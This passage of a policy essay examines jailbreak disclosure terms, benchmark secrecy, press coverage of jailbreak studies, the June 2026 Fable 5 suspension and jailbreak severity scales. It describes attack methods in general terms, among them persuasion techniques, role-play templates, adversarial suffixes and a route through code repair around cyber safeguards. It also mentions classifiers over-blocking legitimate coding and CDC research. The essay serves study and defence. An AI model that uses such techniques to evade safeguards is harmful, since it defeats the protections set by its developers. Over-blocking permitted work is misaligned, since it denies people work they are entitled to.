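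Google is right that the underlying weakness is hard to remove, since models that resist one set of prompts often fail against the next. But developers can block a particular technique quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. By the end of the month, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A report may not lead to a lasting repair, but that is a poor reason to refuse it.

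### What the researcher agrees to

The biology programmes have much stricter terms than a newer Anthropic channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The cyber channel's terms in this table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Highest reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
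| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | NDA covers all findings | Only with Anthropic's consent | After agreeing the timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say that it exists and that they took part, but they may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covers every prompt, reply, finding and communication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms could prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Under its policy on ordinary software flaws, by contrast, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a flaw to every affected company and promises never to restrict them from doing so.

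These terms are especially awkward for university researchers, who need to publish. A team that submits its best attack to a bounty programme may lose the right to decide whether to publish it. If the team stays out, it gives up the reward and the permission to attack the system. The published literature may therefore lack some of the strongest attacks on the best-defended products.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Without it, a participant could publish a working jailbreak before the developer had fixed it, or reveal the developer's test questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose narrower agreements. Under these, researchers would keep harmful replies and full prompts secret, but could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

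Anthropic announced the cyber channel on 30 June 2026, 18 days after a US government order led it to suspend Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure made the channel more open and that the severity of the risk had little to do with it. The timing supports their conclusion, but the subject probably matters too. Anthropic points out that security researchers have long considered responsible disclosure beneficial, because defenders gain more than attackers from learning what to fix. Defenders gain much less from instructions for making a pathogen. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't describe in general terms a jailbreak that no longer works.

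Even the open channels largely let the company decide how long researchers must wait to publish. Anthropic's policy on software flaws supports publication but asks researchers to wait for written notice, and it sets no deadline after which they may publish without it.

### Who decides how serious it is?

Anthropic awards its biology bounties according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to underrate the severity of findings, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They report that developers dispute the severity of findings even from FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of these companies, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Their essay does not include the companies' side of those disputes.

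Publishing a full rubric could make it easier to exploit the grading system, as some of the people who attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want enough detail for a specialist to judge whether a report qualifies, along with an appeal to an independent expert. An appeal would deal with the conflict of interest even if part of the rubric stayed private. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with other companies.

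### What the researcher risks

Trying to get harmful output from a model generally breaks the developer's usage policy, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may also be admitting to a violation. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, take legal action. People accepted into a bounty programme have permission to attack the model, but everyone else has to trust the developer not to penalise them.

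A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy, but it lists red teaming and adversarial testing of its models among the exclusions. The same policy invites people to email in jailbreaks, but because of these exclusions they can't be sure that the promise applies to them. The promise also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close their accounts. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. In 2025 they proposed coordinated reporting of flaws in AI systems.

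Restrictive terms also affect large organisations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested only open-weight models, partly because the terms of closed services may prohibit adversarial testing and partly because a hosted service might retain the benchmark's secret prompts. MLCommons is an industry consortium whose members include major technology companies, so a small university group has little reason to expect clearer terms.

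Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might ignore a report because acknowledging it would create a record that could help prove negligence. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, but their essay gives no example of a company that ignored a report for this reason. A company could also fail to respond because its safety team is understaffed.

### An organisation in the middle

Software security deals with some of these problems through an intermediary. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has accepted reports of flaws, worked with all the affected companies on fixes, and then published advisories, so no single company can keep a reported flaw secret indefinitely.

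Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar organisation for jailbreaks. It would check who was submitting reports, grade the reports by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited waiting period, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund the developers support. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each company took to fix them, which outsiders have no good way to find out.

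The first piece of such a system appeared in July 2026, when researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Researchers who use it no longer need a personal contact at each company. But the tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to engage, so a company that excludes jailbreaks could still leave a report unanswered.

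Jailbreaks may also fit CERT/CC's process less well than software flaws do. A company can usually identify the code that causes a software flaw and release a corrected version. The fix for a jailbreak may be a filter that outsiders can't inspect and that recognises the reported prompts but misses reworded versions. An intermediary would need to retest the model with new variations before telling the public that the problem was fixed.

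Developers can already share such findings privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement could help a jailbreak reported to one company reach the others, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information on how much the members use it.

### What should a paper print?

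A researcher who has reported a jailbreak, or given up on reporting it, still has to decide how much to publish. They can publish anything from a general description of the weakness to the exact prompts, the code that generates them and the model's harmful replies. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a detail only documents the weakness or makes it substantially easier to exploit.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but they don't show that these people get them from academic papers. Users were already trading effective jailbreaks online in 2023.

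The danger also depends on whether anyone can fix the problem. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once, so delaying publication helps protect users. Nobody can change every copy of an open model that people have already downloaded. An attack found on a closed model may also work on open ones, in which case the developer's fix does not make the prompts safe to publish.

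Withholding an attack's code provides less protection than it used to. Fang and colleagues used language models to rebuild eight attacks that had no official code, working from the papers' text. Anyone with similar tools could do the same, though attacks rebuilt without the original code tend to work less well.

Withholding too much also has drawbacks. Other researchers were able to expose the useless answers behind the Scots Gaelic result only because they knew enough about the method to repeat it. Publication can also pressure developers. OpenAI, for example, probably patched its models against the GCG suffixes in JailbreakBench's public archive. A company that ignores private emails may find a public demonstration harder to ignore, and some researchers publish for that reason.

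For closed models, the best compromise is usually to describe the weakness and the measurements publicly, hold back working prompts until the developer has had time to respond, and let trusted reviewers see the harmful replies. Researchers can also reduce the risk by testing requests whose answers are safe to print, as StrongREJECT does, though they learn less this way about the most dangerous subjects.

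Researchers can follow this advice without an official channel, and the existence of a channel does not show that anyone used it. Counting the jailbreak papers that report warning the developer first would require reading their ethics statements, and the count would not show whether the warnings reached the right team or led to a fix.

### A benchmark with secret attacks

Benchmarks have a further reason for secrecy. If developers know the test prompts, they can train a model to refuse those prompts without making it more robust in general. If they know the judge, they can likewise train the model to produce replies the judge scores favourably. JailbreakBench requires people who submit results to publish their attack prompts despite this risk, while MLCommons keeps its benchmark's test prompts secret.

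Maple and colleagues publish the types of attack, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and an overall result for each model. They keep the specific attacks, prompts, code and judge models secret. MLCommons stores the complete evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The team treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the most likely one. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish results more detailed than an average across all models.

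The benchmark covers eight open-weight models, 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, and 11 attacks that each use a single message. The team sent each request plainly and then in altered form. Its main measure, the resilience gap, is the fall in the share of safe replies:

$$\text{gap} = \text{safe replies to plain requests} - \text{safe replies under attack}$$

On average, safe replies fell by 7.57 percentage points under attack, from 88.92% to 81.35%. The average drop was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Those three may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or confused the judge. Role play and fixed templates were the most effective type of attack, producing unsafe replies 35.7% of the time. Models did much worse under attack in the categories they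 had handled best without one. Unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass destruction.

The published error rates make these figures hard to interpret. Against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark and the true share of unsafe replies were $t$, the judge would report

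$$r = 0.836t + 0.379(1-t)$$

If the judge wrongly flagged safe replies as often as it did in its accuracy test, the benchmark would report at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It reports only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged safe replies far less often in the benchmark, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Outsiders can spot this mismatch because MLCommons published the error rates, but they need the secret replies to explain it.

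The team reports another problem that outsiders could not have found. One secret attack used a Qwen model to help write its prompts, and that model was also one of the eight tested, which may have made it look weaker than it is. Maple and colleagues calculate that this would not change the model's grade. Unless an auditor checks, readers have to trust both the admission and the calculation. So far, the outside access the team mentions is a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations.

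The secrecy probably does more to stop developers from tuning their models to the benchmark than to prevent misuse. MLCommons relied on published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions for all its attacks, so a determined attacker can already find them, though not the team's settings or its records of which attacks worked best on which model. The protection against tuning is incomplete because the 264 plain requests came from a public set of about 12,000, but MLCommons plans to switch to a private set.

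## What did the public and governments take from jailbreak findings?

Researchers can't control how reporters and officials interpret an attack's result, even though they choose which details to publish. Reporters often treat evidence that a model stopped refusing as proof that its answer would have helped someone do harm.

### The suffix paper and the DeepSeek test

The July 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported that meaningless strings found using open models could also jailbreak some closed ones. People still remember the general idea three years later. In June 2026, when the US government restricted an Anthropic model because of a jailbreak, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, though that jailbreak used no such strings. Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, *Explained*, accurately mentions specially crafted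 strings that can confuse a model's safety training, but omits which models they work on and whether the resulting answers are useful.

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with an automated attack on 50 requests from HarmBench. The attack succeeded on all 50. If its true success rate on similar requests were below about 94%, the chance of a perfect score would be less than 1 in 20, so the model's refusals were clearly weak. The score is less informative about danger, because HarmBench mixes requests that vary widely in severity, from misinformation to chemical weapons.

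DeepSeek had also released R1's weights, so a determined attacker could train the refusals away without a jailbreak. The result therefore mattered most to companies building products on R1 and expecting it to refuse. The following month, BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI* said DeepSeek was less safe than other AI when it came to "offering help for malicious activities", but gave no measurements of its refusals or the help it provided.

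### Persuading a chatbot

A study from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, got more press attention than most jailbreak papers, probably because its method is easy to understand. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people, such as appeals to authority, also work on GPT-4o mini. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle they compared a persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone, and ran every prompt 1,000 times.

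The journal version, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer reasoning models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) on requests involving six regulated substances, and dropped the insult request. The first two rows of the table use the per-request figures from Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025).

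| Request | Conversations | Complied, control | Complied, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (2025) | 14,000 | 28.1% | 67.4% |
| Lidocaine (2025) | 14,000 | 38.5% | 76.5% |
| Six regulated substances (2026) | 126,000 | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 percentage points in the first study and 16 in the second. The team gives two explanations for the smaller effect. The more plausible one is that reasoning models resist persuasion better. Their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. The other is that the insult was an easier request, but the table doesn't support this, because the effect on lidocaine was almost as large as the effect on insults.

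The 2026 study is the better one, but its percentages don't show how often these models help people make drugs. The team chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because persuasion can't visibly affect a request that always gets the same answer. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% depending on their wording, a wider gap than the average effect of persuasion. About a third of the total increase from persuasion came from one principle, commitment, in which the user first gets the model to agree to an easier request.

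The team graded replies on three levels. A partial answer named the chemicals but left out details such as quantities, and a full answer included them. Grading replies by detail is better than counting refusals, but it doesn't show whether a synthesis would work.

Coverage of the first study was mixed. In *Researchers used persuasion techniques to manipulate ChatGPT into breaking its own rules*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in Fortune that lidocaine is legal and that the techniques worked less well on the larger GPT-4o, which made it clear that the requests were mild. But he also wrote that the model explained how to make lidocaine 5% of the time "on its own", rising to 95% when the user invoked a famous AI researcher. The 5% came from a single control prompt. Across all the controls, the model complied with 38.5% of the lidocaine requests, so it refused much less often to begin with than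 the article implied. GeekWire also named both requests. ZME Science's headline was about getting AI to say "all sorts of dangerous things", which poorly describes an insult the user had asked for.

Neither this coverage nor the study established that the lidocaine instructions would work. Coverage of the 2026 version was somewhat more careful, and PsyPost explained that newer models often give partial information instead of refusing outright. The university's own publicity was less careful. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* opened with the US government's action against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and presented the Wharton research as timely, although the study had tested neither model and had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

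### The Fable 5 suspension

Researchers at Amazon, not a university, found the jailbreak with the largest political effect so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

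The finding reached the government within days. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, which relies on second-hand press reports. CyberScoop reports that an Amazon threat intelligence report alarmed the administration. Officials feared people could use the jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks, and described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

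On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. CNAS calls the ban the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, and writes that it came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said in a statement that day, quoted by Willison, that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

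At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped establish bug bounties, read the report behind the order. She says the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that a model can't lose this ability without becoming worse at fixing bugs. According to Techzine, she and more than a hundred other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions.

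On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it gave a slightly more serious account, adding that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This may not contradict Moussouris, because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix is meant to stop. An official could see such code as a weapon even if a programmer considered it a routine test.

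Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something worse on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the company was assessing its own product.

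Everyone in this dispute had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic, worth roughly $1 trillion according to Fortune (2026), wanted its best public model back on sale. It had also helped create the alarm by saying that Mythos 5 was better than all but the most skilled experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also develops its own. The administration was responsible for national security, but it was also in a wider quarrel with Anthropic. Axios, as quoted by Willison, reported that a source familiar with the administration's thinking believed a change of attitude at the company might settle the matter. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, but she and the other signatories work in a field whose practitioners want access to these tools.

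The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a statement quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say whether the original finding had been serious. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

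The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique almost every time, but it also wrongly flags more harmless coding work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first release too restrictive. The system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If that is right, the fix satisfied the government but withholds little from attackers.

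A potentially more serious finding caused no comparable alarm. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its release document for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. The government acted on the finding that a trusted company had brought to senior officials, so how a finding reached the government may have mattered as much as its severity.

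### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the two sides had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures:

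| Measure | What it asks | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
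| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a minimum level, and can raise it if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor ignores the other measures and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

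According to Anthropic's evidence, widely available models could identify the vulnerabilities from the Amazon finding and write the same exploit. The capability gain would therefore be zero, so an assessor using the scale would stop there and rate the finding CJS-0.

Another assessor might decide that the technique saves an expert a little time and give it one point for capability gain. The other three measures would then count. The technique would earn some points for breadth because it worked on several vulnerabilities. It would probably get a middling score for ease because it starts with a simple request but needs manual work afterwards. It would get the maximum score for discoverability because the press has described how it works. That score could have been close to zero when Amazon's researchers had just found the technique and told only trusted parties, so news coverage of a jailbreak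 can raise its severity. A one-point disagreement over capability gain can therefore move a finding from informational to something a company has to act on.

The starting point also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious. The same behaviour today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner can find the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes other examples, including a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack (CJS-4) and a harmless exercise like those in common tutorials (CJS-0).

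An assessor can answer few of these questions from an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a jailbreak works on 45 of 50 hacking requests, but a search engine or an unprotected model could have answered all of them. A paper would report an ASR of 90%, but the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 on the scale. Another jailbreak might work on only one request in 50, an ASR of 2%, but reveal an unknown flaw in software that banks use. An assessor could give that jailbreak a high rating even though the technique is narrow and unreliable.

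The attack success rate (ASR) can still help assess breadth if the requests cover different tasks, and ease if the paper reports how many attempts each success took. It does not measure capability gain, and some good benchmarks rule out such gain by design. StrongREJECT, for example, deliberately uses questions that people can answer with a search engine, so most successes on it would score low on a scale that measures gain beyond what attackers can already do.

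### A newer framework and its critics

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four measures that closely match Anthropic's, though each is scored from 0 to 3, while Anthropic's go up to 4. The first two make up severity and the other two make up likelihood.

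Capability gain remains the most important measure, and it now sets both an upper and a lower limit on the result, whatever the other scores. Tom's Hardware's example of a zero is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic, a service criminals can already buy. The top score, 3, means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero can still be harmful, but is a matter for a company's ordinary policies and security procedures.

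Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises two good objections to Anthropic's draft, and both also apply to the newer framework. Companies would be rating jailbreaks of their own models, as if software makers scored their own bugs. The measures also leave out what the model is connected to, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot. Two decades of scoring software flaws suggest that this omission matters. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) provided a shared vocabulary, but organisations also used its scores to decide what to fix first, and the scores were a poor guide to that. The US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on them.

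Resilient Cyber would prefer a scale maintained by an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation that is developing one for AI systems in general. Its author also discloses an interest, as a founding member of that project. CNAS proposes four further measures: how many subjects a jailbreak covers, whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could reproduce it. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and then apply these measures. If such a process had existed in June, the government could have learned that weaker models produced the same results before it issued the order. Anthropic did most of that testing afterwards.

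### What policy documents rely on

Policymakers have used university papers more for definitions and examples than for current evidence. CNAS uses a figure from Shen and colleagues' study of user-written prompts to explain what a jailbreak is, and the "Do Anything Now" prompt to show what "universal" means. For evidence of how secure models are now, it relies on Anthropic's classifier tests and the UK AI Security Institute. The best-known figures in the institute's trends report come from attacks by its own staff, who can work with developers before a model's release, as few universities can.

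The government testers also write attack papers. In February 2026 the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that learns only from whether the target blocked each attempt. CNAS credits it with beginning "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery" and notes that the institute then found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The six-hour result doesn't demonstrate a new era, because the institute had needed a little over seven hours to jailbreak a well-defended system the year before.

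Academic attacks also enter official practice through standards. MLCommons built an earlier version of its jailbreak benchmark from publicly known attacks and intended the results to provide auditable records for frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. If companies start using such a benchmark to show compliance, audits could include attacks from university papers, along with any weakness in how the benchmark judges replies.

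People can also present a single researcher's result as an official position when they repeat it. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible jailbreak. Resilient Cyber credits Vassilev but later writes that "NIST has proven this mathematically". The proof also doesn't establish how much time and skill it takes to find a working jailbreak, which is what matters most to a regulator.

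### Fallible, but how fallible?

Reporters and officials seem to have learned from jailbreak research that a model's safeguards can fail. Newspaper guides now explain role play, disguised requests and gradual persuasion to general readers, and Anthropic openly says that making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. Some of the credit belongs to ChatGPT users, who were posting jailbreaks before most of the papers appeared. Press coverage shows what people were told, but measuring how much the public took in would require surveys.

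The same coverage has been much worse at separating trivial failures from serious ones, and researchers are partly to blame. They use "jailbreak" for an insult, a recipe for a legal anaesthetic and help with a biological weapon, and they often report all of these as one kind of percentage. Some exaggeration starts in their own publicity, although publicity can also understate a result. *Call Me A Jerk*'s summary page describes GPT-4o mini as 65% more likely to comply after a claim of authority. The figures for the two requests suggest a rise of 65 percentage points, from about 18% to 83%, so the page understated the effect.

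Security can be exaggerated in the same way. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". The test counted only universal jailbreaks as failures, so an attack that got answers to half the questions about chemical weapons would not have counted. The result is impressive, but it does not mean the models refused everything.

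Recent reporting is better when it includes how dangerous the answers were and whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) covered a later Cisco test in which researchers steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about biological weapons within five turns. The headline used the highest success rate, 88%, which doesn't measure how dangerous the information was. But the article also reported that biology experts had judged some of ChatGPT's answers to users' questions about poisons "dangerously accurate", and that Claude had blocked US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention researchers during a hantavirus outbreak.
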